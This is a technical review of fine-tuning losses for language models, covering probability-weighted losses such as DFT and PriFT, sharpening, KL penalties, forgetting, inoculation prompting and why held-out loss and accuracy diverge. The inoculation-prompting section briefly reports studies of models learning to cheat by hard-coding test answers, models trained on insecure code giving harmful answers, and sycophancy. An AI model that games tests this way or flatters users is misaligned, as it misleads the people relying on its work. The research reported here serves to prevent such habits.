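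When α is above 1, putting all the probability on the most common token still gives the lowest possible loss, but training may not get there. With α = 2 and the same 60:40 split, gradient descent on the logits moves towards the more common continuation only if the model starts with a probability of at least 0.4 on it. Below that, training ends on the rarer one. With α = 10 the threshold is 0.49, so training almost always ends on whichever continuation the base model preferred. With minus p as the loss, training moves towards the more common continuation from any starting point, although it can be very slow if the model starts with little probability on it.

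Real fine-tuning stops well short of these limits. An exact prefix of a long solution rarely occurs twice, and when a prefix has only one continuation, every loss in the family is minimized by giving that continuation a probability of 1. The losses have different optima only where the model treats several prefixes as alike and the examples disagree about what follows. Sharpening helps there if the 40% are mistakes, but it discards something useful if they are an equally good method of solution. If the 60% are the mistakes, minus p makes the model worse.

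### Which tokens help in maths

The weights explain much of the α sweep. Puzzle performance was best at α = 0.1, where a token with probability 0.01 keeps 63% of its NLL weight, and collapsed as α approached 1, where it keeps only 1%. Maths accuracy levelled off between about α = 1 and α = 10, although the peak weight moves from tokens with probability 0.5 to tokens with probability 0.91. In maths, the way weight is distributed among likely tokens seems to matter little once unlikely tokens have almost no weight.

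Li and colleagues tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They ranked the training tokens by the base model's probability for them, then trained on only those above or below a cut-off. The complete solutions stayed in the model's input, but the excluded tokens did not enter the loss. They repeated this with NLL, $-p$ and a third loss, $\log(1-p)$, which weights each token by $p$ and so favours tokens that are already close to certain.

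Training on low-probability tokens hurt accuracy under all three losses. Most of NLL's shortfall came from the least likely 10% of tokens. All three losses gave their best results when training used only the most likely 10%.

That last result is hard to explain if SFT works by teaching mathematics. The base model's average token probability on this dataset was already 0.80, so the top tenth of tokens must have had probabilities close to 1, leaving little to learn from them. Training on such tokens could still sharpen the model's predictions or make its answer format more consistent, as DFT may have done within its first few updates. The experiment is good evidence that fitting the unlikely tokens did harm in this setup, but also suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than new mathematical knowledge.

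Wu and colleagues found that the training tokens to which their DFT model gave the lowest probabilities were mostly punctuation and common words such as "the" and "let", so unlikely tokens aren't necessarily mathematical errors. Based on the 60:40 example, we would expect such low probabilities wherever several wordings are possible and the training answer uses a less common one. NLL would keep raising the probability of that wording, which would somewhat lower the probabilities of the alternatives.

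The same weighting hurts performance when an unlikely token carries a fact that the model lacks, because a token's probability alone cannot distinguish a missing fact from an arbitrary choice of wording. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

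### Wrong labels

Zhang and Sabuncu introduced this family of losses for training on mislabelled images, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). The losses are a compromise between NLL and $1-p$. NLL emphasizes difficult examples and so tends to fit wrong labels, while $1-p$ resists wrong labels but took much longer to train even on clean data. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues add in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) that existing versions of the compromise tend to underfit complex datasets. An untrained image classifier with 100 classes gives the right class a probability of about 0.01, and three of the four base models gave the puzzle tokens similarly low probabilities. The slow training with $1-p$ on images and the failure on the puzzles may well have the same cause.

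Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the better loss changes with the prior. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and only its very first moment. The quantity that training should reduce is a risk,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[p_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the true next token, which may differ from the token in the training data. The theorem compares two losses, one of which has a steeper slope at every probability, as NLL does compared with minus p. It concludes that the steeper loss reduces the risk faster at the weak end and the shallower one at the strong end. The main assumptions are:

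- At the weak end, the base model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.
- At the strong end, the true token and the training token have probabilities that sum to at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, whatever the context. Enough of these sums also lie below 0.95 to leave room for improvement.
- Each context has exactly one true token and one training token, and training can adjust the logits directly, without the distortions that a real network's parameters introduce.
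- The training token is wrong at a suitable rate.

The theorem uses the expected value of minus p, where p is the probability of the true token, as the risk to compare both losses. It shows which loss raises mean token probability faster at the start of training, and does not cover the accuracy of a finished solution. To support the strong-end assumption, Li and colleagues report that between 73% and 81% of the maths training tokens start with a probability above 0.55, depending on the base model. That is an average over the dataset, whereas the theorem requires the condition to hold in every context.

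The result depends mainly on the assumption about wrong tokens. If the training token is correct, then by the proof's formula the risk falls at a rate proportional to $p$ under NLL and to $p^2$ under minus p, with the same remaining factor, so NLL is faster at every probability below 1, however strong the prior. Minus p can overtake NLL only because NLL reacts more strongly to wrong training tokens.

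In one example, a model answering a four-option question assigns probability 0.85 to the right option and 0.05 to each of the others. Under the theorem's simplified conditions, NLL makes faster initial progress if fewer than about 2.7% of the labels are wrong. Above that rate, minus p is faster, and above 15%, the first step with NLL increases the risk. A strong prior therefore favours minus p when the data contain even a few errors, but minus p has no advantage on clean data.

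Another problem is that the theorem, as printed, does not cover the example Li and colleagues give, with NLL as $f_2$ and minus p as $f_1$. It requires two constants with $c < 10d$, such that $p(f_2'-f_1')$ stays above $-c$ for probabilities up to 0.55 and below $-d$ from 0.55 to 0.95. For these losses the expression equals $p-1$, which forces $c$ above 1 and $d$ below 0.05, so the condition fails. The conclusion could still be true for this pair, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

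Wrong labels also appeared to matter in the OpenBookQA experiment. Qwen2.5-14B answered about 82% of the questions correctly before training. Training on clean labels raised this to 95.0% with NLL and 93.4% with minus p. With corrupted labels, accuracy was 27.0% with NLL and 91.6% with minus p. The clean-label gap between the two losses was 1.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A smaller gap would be expected if the larger model already gave the right options higher probabilities, because $p$ and $p^2$ are then closer together.

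It is unclear why accuracy fell as low as 27% with NLL. A model that matched the corrupted labels perfectly would still rank the right option highest as long as it was the most common label. Even if the model sampled its answers, about 73% of the labels would have to be wrong to bring accuracy down that far. Li and colleagues do not state what share of the labels was wrong. Either the corruption was heavier or more systematic than their description suggests, or the large updates towards wrong labels damaged the model in a way that this calculation, which assumes a perfect fit, leaves out.

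### Progressive sharpening

With DFT, the weights change as the model changes. A token that becomes more likely gets a larger weight relative to its rivals, which makes it more likely still. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, analysed this loop by dividing training into stages. In each stage they hold the weights fixed and assume that the model reaches the optimum for those weights, which gives

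$$p_{k+1}(v) \propto r(v)\,p_k(v), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_k(v) \propto p_0(v)\,r(v)^k.$$

The ratio between two tokens grows exponentially with the number of stages. With the 60:40 split and a base model that gives each continuation 0.5, the commoner one rises to 0.60 after one stage, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. If the base model starts it at only 0.2, it still reaches 0.93 after ten. The limit is a probability of 1 on the commonest token, in agreement with the direct calculation for minus p. A weight of $p^\alpha$ with α below 1 also sharpens the model, but that process settles at the distribution $r^{1/(1-\alpha)}$ derived above. (A stage here is a full optimisation with fixed weights, so these numbers do not translate into counts of ordinary training steps.)

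*PriFT* measured the loop in LLaMA-2-7B during DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions. It sorted the answer tokens of 64 held-out examples into five groups by their probability under the base model and tracked each group's median probability. The medians that started highest soon approached 1, and the lowest fell towards 0. Ordinary SFT showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Hu and colleagues likewise found that DFT moved the model's predictions further from the base model than NLL did. The name "prior-leaning" is thus slightly misleading, because minus p follows the base model's preferences between tokens but can move the model far from the base model's actual probabilities.

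Sharpening is a disadvantage when one samples several answers. Hu and colleagues trained on 10,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples and sampled eight solutions per test problem. The table gives averages over the same five maths benchmarks as before.

| Base model | Training | Average accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NLL | 33.9% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DFT | 35.9% | 49.8% |
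| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 42.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | NLL | 36.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DFT | 42.1% | 58.5% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT gave a slightly higher average score than NLL, but the model solved far fewer problems when given eight attempts at each. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT did better than NLL on both measures, so it does not always reduce the variety of solutions. Neither loss improved Qwen3-8B-Base over its performance before fine-tuning.

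In Hu and colleagues' experiments, DFT led NLL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by only 2 points, compared with about 14 in the earlier studies. They sampled at temperature 0.7 from only the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. These settings exclude many of the stray tokens that an NLL-trained model might otherwise sample, and they raised even the untrained model well above its earlier scores. The training set was also smaller and the learning rate lower, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling. Still, it considerably strengthens the suspicion that sharper predictions produced much of the original gap.

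### Ways to limit the sharpening

One remedy is to penalise movement away from the base model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds the term $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ to DFT, with λ = 0.05. If the base model gives a token nonzero probability, this term grows without limit as the fine-tuned model's probability for that token approaches zero, so the token cannot disappear completely. In the 60:40 example, if the base model gives the two continuations equal probability, training ends at probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 instead of 1 and 0.

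The penalty helped most in medicine. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% before training. After training on 10,000 questions, it averaged 33.4% with NLL, 29.2% with DFT and 42.0% with DFT plus the penalty. Adding the same kind of penalty to NLL gave only 31.0%, so the benefit came from combining the penalty with DFT. In maths, where DFT already did well, adding the penalty changed Qwen2.5-7B's average by between −0.5 and +4.5 points, depending on the amount of data.

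Another method, TALR, sets a minimum token weight so that the model can still learn from tokens whose probability is near zero. *PriFT* includes TALR among its baselines.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* that the weight should also depend on how many plausible alternatives the model predicts. They compare the target token's rank in the model's predictions with the expected rank of a token sampled from those predictions. A target ranked tenth gets a roughly neutral weight if the model spreads its probability over many synonyms, but a higher weight if the model is nearly certain of another token. Their formula keeps every weight between 0.5 and 2, a much narrower range than DFT's.

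This separates arbitrary wording from confident mistakes, which probability alone cannot do. However, a wrong label on a question the model answers correctly also looks like a confident mistake, so the method would give more weight to the same labels that caused the harm in OpenBookQA. Hu and colleagues, like *PriFT*, instead take the token weights from a frozen copy of the base model, so the weights stay fixed during training and the loop stops.

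## Matching a training distribution and correcting a prior

Taking token weights from a frozen base model makes sense only if the base model's predictions are worth preserving. Ordinary SFT doesn't assume this, because with enough training, NLL moves the model to the distribution of the example answers, whatever the base model predicted. An engineer who mainly wants fewer wrong answers may need much less than a full match to that distribution.

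Matching a training distribution means reproducing every regularity of the examples, including arbitrary wording. Correcting a prior changes the model only where its existing predictions produce wrong answers. The two aims can lead to the same accuracy with very different training fit.

### Wording and correctness

Suppose a base model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" in one of three ways, and every training example uses the full sentence. Each answer counts as a single unit in the table, so the NLL is per answer.

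| Model | "Canberra." | "The capital is Canberra." | "Sydney." | Accuracy | NLL on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.20 |
| Corrected | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 100% | 1.10 |
| Matched | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Correcting the model removes "Sydney." and keeps the two right answers in their original two-to-one ratio. This fixes every error but lowers the NLL by only about 0.1. The other 1.1 comes from a difference in wording, and removing it does not improve accuracy.

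Which features are arbitrary depends on the purpose. If the engineer wants full sentences, the wording is part of the goal and matching is the right aim. But the examples alone don't show which of their features matter. To correct a model without also matching the wording, an engineer needs something besides the examples, such as a grader that recognises right answers or an assumption about which of the base model's predictions to trust.

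### The smallest change that achieves a goal

To make correction precise, let $R(y)$ be a reward for answer $y$ and $p_0(y)$ the base model's probability for it. The KL divergence measures how far a new distribution $p$ has moved from $p_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The corrected model should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),$$

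where the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big).$$

Now suppose the base model is wrong more often than right, with probabilities of 0.6 for Sydney, 0.3 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. The reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies Canberra's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.39$, so the three weights are 0.6, 2.22 and 0.1. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of about 0.21 for Sydney, 0.76 for Canberra and 0.03 for Melbourne.

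Sydney is still six times as likely as Melbourne, because both answers receive the same reward. Of all the distributions that give Canberra 0.76, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, 0.45. Putting all the probability on Canberra would give a divergence of 1.20. With $\beta=1$, Canberra would reach only 0.54, and with $\beta=0.1$ it would exceed 0.999. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the answers with the highest reward keep any probability, in the same proportions as in the base model, which gives the "corrected" row of the table.

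The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with $p_0$ as the prior, $\exp(R/\beta)$ in the role of the evidence, and $p^*$ as the posterior. In the example, the reward counts as evidence that favours Canberra by 7.4 to 1. The analogy helps explain why the base model's preferences survive wherever the reward does not distinguish between answers. It is limited, though, because the engineer chooses $\beta$, so no observation justifies the figure of 7.4. If the engineer applies the same reward again, starting from $p^*$, the probability of Canberra rises to 0.96 although nobody has learned anything new.

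The prior is also a prior over text, so a base model may favour "Sydney" because people often write it, whether or not it is likely to be true. The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on geography can therefore change its answers about chemistry in ways the formula doesn't predict.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

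If correcting a prior has a practical advantage over matching a distribution, it should do less damage to a model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Across dozens of training settings, it improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the other benchmarks. SFT reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more on the other benchmarks, with the largest losses after training on maths.

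To find the cause, they built a small image task with several correct answers per image. The network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. SFT trained the network on one arbitrarily chosen correct label, while reinforcement learning rewarded any of them. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier.

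The KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, with a single curve fitting both training methods. Changes in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in its internal activations explained about half. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which is still substantial for a measure that requires no data from the old tasks.

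Shenfeld and colleagues then ran SFT on the label distribution closest to the starting network's predictions among all those with perfect parity accuracy. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Separately, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. Much of the forgetting therefore came from the arbitrary labels rather than from SFT itself.

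The paper's explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage starts from filtering. If one samples answers from a model and keeps only the correct ones, the kept answers follow the fully correct distribution closest to the model, as measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$. In the capital-city table, this gives 0.67 and 0.33. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward repeats a similar step, and a theorem in the paper shows that it ends at the closest correct solution. The theorem assumes that the model can represent any mixture of two distributions it can represent individually, which is not true of neural networks in general. An experiment on the science questions supports the explanation more directly. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full reinforcement learning method, while an offline method that also learned from wrong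 answers forgot about as much as SFT.

The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, whereas the theorem uses $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$. The difference hardly matters in the image task, where the theorem's version explained 93% of the variation. It could matter more for language models, because the two can differ greatly if training nearly eliminates an answer that was plausible under the base model.

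### Weighting examples by the base model's support

SFT usually has no grader, so it can't apply the reward formula directly. *PriFT* uses the base model's predictions as a substitute. Its simpler version multiplies each token's NLL by the probability that the frozen base model gives to that token. Because these weights stay fixed, training corresponds to a single stage of Hu and colleagues' analysis of DFT and leads towards

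$$q_v\propto p_0(v)\,r_v.$$

This is the reward formula with $r_v$, the share of training examples that continue with token $v$, in place of $\exp(R/\beta)$. A continuation keeps a high probability only if it is both common in the data and plausible to the base model. But if the data contain only one continuation for a context, $q_v$ goes to 1, as it does under NLL. The weight then affects only how quickly the model learns that token, so much of the method's caution depends on stopping training early.

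The other version, PriFT-mass, either trains on a target token or skips it. It adds up the base model's probabilities for the target and every token no more likely than it, and trains on the target only if the total is at least 0.5. The base model's most likely token always passes, even when many plausible alternatives make its probability modest.

The table gives averages over five maths benchmarks after training on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples.

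| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@16 | Qwen3-8B-Base, average | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 64.1% | 29.9% | 66.4% |
| NLL | 23.5% | 55.5% | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| DFT | 35.9% | 53.9% | 36.4% | 57.4% |
| PriFT, probability weights | 39.7% | 68.6% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| PriFT-mass | 40.7% | 69.6% | 39.2% | 65.6% |

Freezing DFT's weights, as the first version of PriFT does, raised pass@16 by about 15 points on one model and 6 on the other. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 51.8% on four coding tests before fine-tuning, 43.9% after fine-tuning with NLL, and about 55% after fine-tuning with either version of PriFT. But PriFT lowered the model's HumanEval+ score, which had been 83%, so it didn't fully preserve what the model could already do.

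It is less clear that PriFT works by keeping the model close to its starting point. On medical questions, PriFT moved LLaMA-2-7B much less than DFT did, but about as far as ordinary NLL. By the measure in *RL's Razor*, PriFT should therefore forget roughly as much as NLL. Another result from the medical experiments fits poorly with the idea of prior support. The model averaged 31.4% before training and 35.8% after training with frozen probability weights. Training only on the half of the tokens that were most likely under the base model gave 30.6%, while training only on the other half gave 35.7%. In this domain, most of the useful training signal seems to have come from the unlikely tokens.

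### Making the examples less surprising

An engineer can also keep the answers and the loss the same and change the prompt, so that the model already assigns high probability to the part of the answers it shouldn't learn. Two groups independently developed this idea under the name inoculation prompting.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits, which it carried over to unrelated questions. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

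The training answers were identical in all these runs, so they alone can't explain which habit the model generalised. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to answer in Spanish everywhere. For example, if the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 0.05 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, the weight on that token under NLL falls from 0.95 to 0.10. The capitals are still unexpected, so they keep most of their weight.

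Several results fit this account. Prompts that describe the unwanted behaviour work, while a similarly worded prompt that doesn't mention it fails. The researchers also taught a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a matching experiment with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

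In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each instruction brought out an unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it prevented the model from learning that behaviour. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, they trained Qwen2-7B on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. None of the instructions made the model cheat before training, yet inoculation still worked. With two of the four instructions, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, although every training example was a cheat. The instructions may have made cheating more probable without making it common enough to appear in samples, but the simple account doesn't predict this result.

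In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher on that project explained the effect slightly differently, saying that the instruction makes the model behave *worse* than the training data. Under NLL, training pushes a token's logit, on average, by the token's share in the data minus the model's probability for it. If an instruction raises the probability of bad behaviour above its share in the data, training pushes that probability down.

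Part of the effect may come from using the same prompt throughout training. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can tie a habit to that prompt, so that the habit fades when the prompt is absent. This can happen whether or not the prompt made the data less surprising. It could explain why GPT-4.1 also learned capitals less well when the researchers inoculated it against Spanish. Riché and Warncke, who had both worked on the Spanish experiment, write that they couldn't determine exactly how large this effect is, and that it seems to depend heavily on the setup. It can't be the full explanation, because unrelated prompts did much worse than relevant ones in both original papers.

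Inoculation also doesn't erase what the model has learned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious still gave harmful answers under some harmless system prompts. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), unwanted behaviour returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. The training loss is measured with the instruction in the prompt, so a good fit reveals little about how the model behaves without it.

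Preventing a bad habit is different from correcting an existing error. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested whether models would reject users' false claims about greatest common divisors and give the right answer. Models trained with inoculation prompting rarely did both.

### Weak priors and wrong priors

The difference between matching and correcting shrinks when the base model has little worth preserving. If the base model spreads its probability evenly over all the possible answers, the prior drops out of the reward formula, leaving $\exp(R/\beta)$. If there is also only one right answer, as in the letter puzzles, the corrected and matched distributions are the same.

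Correcting the prior without examples is also very slow in such cases. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000. With $\beta=0.5$, the reward formula raises it to less than 1 in 1,000, and $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.11 to make the answer more likely than not. A method that learns from the model's own samples would need 10,000 attempts on average to find one correct answer, while a single demonstration provides one. This is a strong reason to use SFT for unfamiliar tasks, even if it also teaches some arbitrary wording.

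But a low probability for the training answer can also mean that the base model is confident in a different answer. Suppose it gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.05, and 90% of the training examples correctly say Canberra. Enough training with NLL raises Canberra to 0.90. PriFT's probability weights raise it to only 0.32, so the model's most likely answer is still wrong. PriFT-mass would exclude the Canberra examples from the loss. It would exclude them even with the milder prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because Canberra and Melbourne together have a probability of only 0.4.

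A reward can overcome a wrong prior if $\beta$ is small enough, because the grader detects the error. Methods that rely only on the base model's probabilities lack this information, and they preserve a mistake more strongly when the base model is more confident in it. *PriFT* acknowledges that raw probability weights can suppress necessary learning in subjects the base model knows poorly, and leaves tasks with weaker prior support to future work.

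### Likelihood training and reinforcement learning

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution about concluding that SFT matches a training distribution while reinforcement learning corrects a prior. It studies two ways to train a language model on human preferences, where people choose the better of two answers. One adjusts the language model directly to make those choices likely. The other first trains a reward model to predict the choices, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers with high predicted reward.

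Under ideal conditions, both approaches have the same best solutions. The log-probability that a language model gives to an answer is a kind of reward. If the reward models and the language models can express the same set of rewards, fitting either to the same choices finds the same reward function, and perfect reinforcement learning turns that function back into the corresponding language model. Sampling new answers adds no human information.

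However, the likelihood in this theorem is the likelihood of people's choices between answers, not of the answers themselves. People who don't care whether an answer says "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra" will choose each about equally often, so a model can fit their choices without copying either wording. The theorem therefore doesn't show that copying demonstrations is equivalent to rewarding correct answers. Swamy and colleagues also have a narrower result for SFT. It shows that a simple form of one method, which contrasts each demonstration with the model's own answer, has the same average update as SFT.

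They also write fine-tuning as a single objective, which for SFT amounts to

$$\text{NLL}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0).$$

The first term favours matching the training distribution, and the second favours staying near the base model, which does not in itself correct the base model's errors. In the capital-city table, $\beta=1$ gives about 0.66 to the full sentence, 0.29 to "Canberra." and 0.05 to "Sydney." The penalty preserves the base model's ratio between the correct "Canberra." and the incorrect "Sydney." because nothing in this objective distinguishes them.

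The two approaches to preference training gave different results in a summarisation experiment reported in the revised text of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. The experiment used a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with ones written by people. The model trained directly on the preferences won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass raised this to 52.2%. The researchers then trained a reward model on the same preferences and used it to rank new summaries sampled from the language model. After training on those rankings, the original SFT model won 56.1% and the directly trained model won 59.3%. All the runs used the same loss function and settings, so the new samples were the main difference.

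Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to a gap between generating and verifying. It may take less data to learn what makes a summary good than to learn how to write one. A reward model can learn the simpler rule first, and reinforcement learning then searches only among language models that score well under that rule. On this view, the two methods could have the same target and still differ in how close they get to it with limited data.

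They tested the idea in two settings where writing a summary was hardly more complex than judging it. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point. In the second, they scored summaries by their overlap with a hidden reference text. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The advantage disappeared, with scores of 0.354 for direct training and 0.352 after the extra round.

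Both results fit the explanation, and the researchers' tests counted against several alternatives, including more varied training data and better control of the distance from the starting model. The finding about distance doesn't contradict *RL's Razor*, which used distance to explain the loss of old abilities, not success on the new task. But all these experiments concern summarisation, and very short summaries differ from ordinary ones in more ways than how hard they are to write. The explanation also predicts that the advantage will vanish with unlimited data. When the researchers varied the amount of preference data, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even their full dataset was far too small for direct training to catch up.

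## Why loss and accuracy can move apart

When examples are scarce, engineers usually train on them several times. Held-out loss then often starts to rise while the model's answers are still improving, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not give the best answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts. Held-out loss began to rise after one epoch because of overfitting, but further epochs still improved human ratings and reward-model scores. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and found no correlation between perplexity and answer quality, so they used 50 held-out prompts to pick checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

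Both results concern chat, where a question has many good answers and held-out loss partly measures how well the model predicts one writer's wording. Later work found the same pattern on tasks with a definite measure of success. Kopiczko and colleagues reported it for long chain-of-thought training. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) covers agents, models that take a series of actions to complete a task. In 10 of 11 runs, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most successful checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned household tasks in a text-based game over 50 epochs. Its success rate could keep improving long after held-out loss reached its minimum, although in some settings it dropped sharply late in training.

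Choosing a checkpoint by its loss usually seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them on maths. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out NLL gave accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than keeping the last checkpoint (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). The median gap between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 points. These were short runs on small datasets, so the reduction in accuracy could be larger in a 50-epoch run.

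### Confident mistakes

NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh an improvement everywhere else. Suppose an engineer tests two checkpoints on ten held-out questions, each with a one-token answer.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6, with probability 0.6 on each right answer | 7, with probability 0.99 on each right answer |
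| Questions answered wrongly | 4, with probability 0.3 on each right answer | 3, with probability 0.001 on each right answer |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Mean probability of the right answer | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| NLL | 0.79 | 2.08 |

The three mistakes account for more than 99% of the later checkpoint's loss. If it had given the right answer in each of those three cases a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, its NLL would be 0.70, lower than the earlier checkpoint's, with the same answers as before.

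The higher loss reflects a real fault in calibration. The later checkpoint assigns a probability near 1 to every answer it chooses, but three in ten of those answers are wrong. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide when to trust the model, but it does not affect a score that counts only right answers.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, explain why training can keep raising confidence after it has stopped changing most answers. They study a linear classifier, which computes a score $w \cdot x$ for each input $x$. The sign of the score determines the predicted class, and its size determines the confidence. If some choice of weights $w$ classifies every training example correctly, the data are separable, and multiplying those weights by 2 lowers the loss on every training example. Larger weights are always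 better, so no finite setting minimises the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training examples, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The training loss shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but if the final boundary misclassifies even one held-out example, the held-out loss eventually grows like $\log t$.

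Suppose nine held-out examples have a score of 2 in favour of the right class and one has a score of 2 in favour of the wrong class. Doubling the weights raises these scores to 4. Accuracy stays at 90%, but the mean loss rises from 0.33 to 0.42. If the boundary also moves to a slightly better position, accuracy rises along with the loss.

Soudry and colleagues observed an image classifier whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The size of the weights in its last layer doubled. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) likewise reports that image classifiers can overfit negative log-likelihood (NLL) without overfitting the error rate, and that overfitting NLL helped accuracy.

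The theorem does not apply directly to language models. Fine-tuning normally uses a version of the Adam optimiser, and Soudry and colleagues show that Adam can converge to a different boundary. Text is also not separable where the same words have several continuations. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, studies this second problem in a simplified model. There, training matches the ratios between continuations that appear in the data, while the weights grow without limit in other directions, which widens the margin over continuations that never appear. In the 60:40 example, the two continuations would keep their ratio, but a third, equally good wording that is absent from the data would become ever less likely. The loss on held-out answers that use this wording would rise even if the model still solved the problem.

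Loss can also rise on both right and wrong answers without lowering multiple-choice accuracy, which depends only on the gap between the two losses. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), researchers pretrained a conventional one-billion-parameter language model for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. The loss (negative log-likelihood) on both the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions eventually rose, but the gap kept widening. For example, if the right option's loss rises from 2 to 3 and the wrong option's from 2.5 to 4, the model predicts both less well, but the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.

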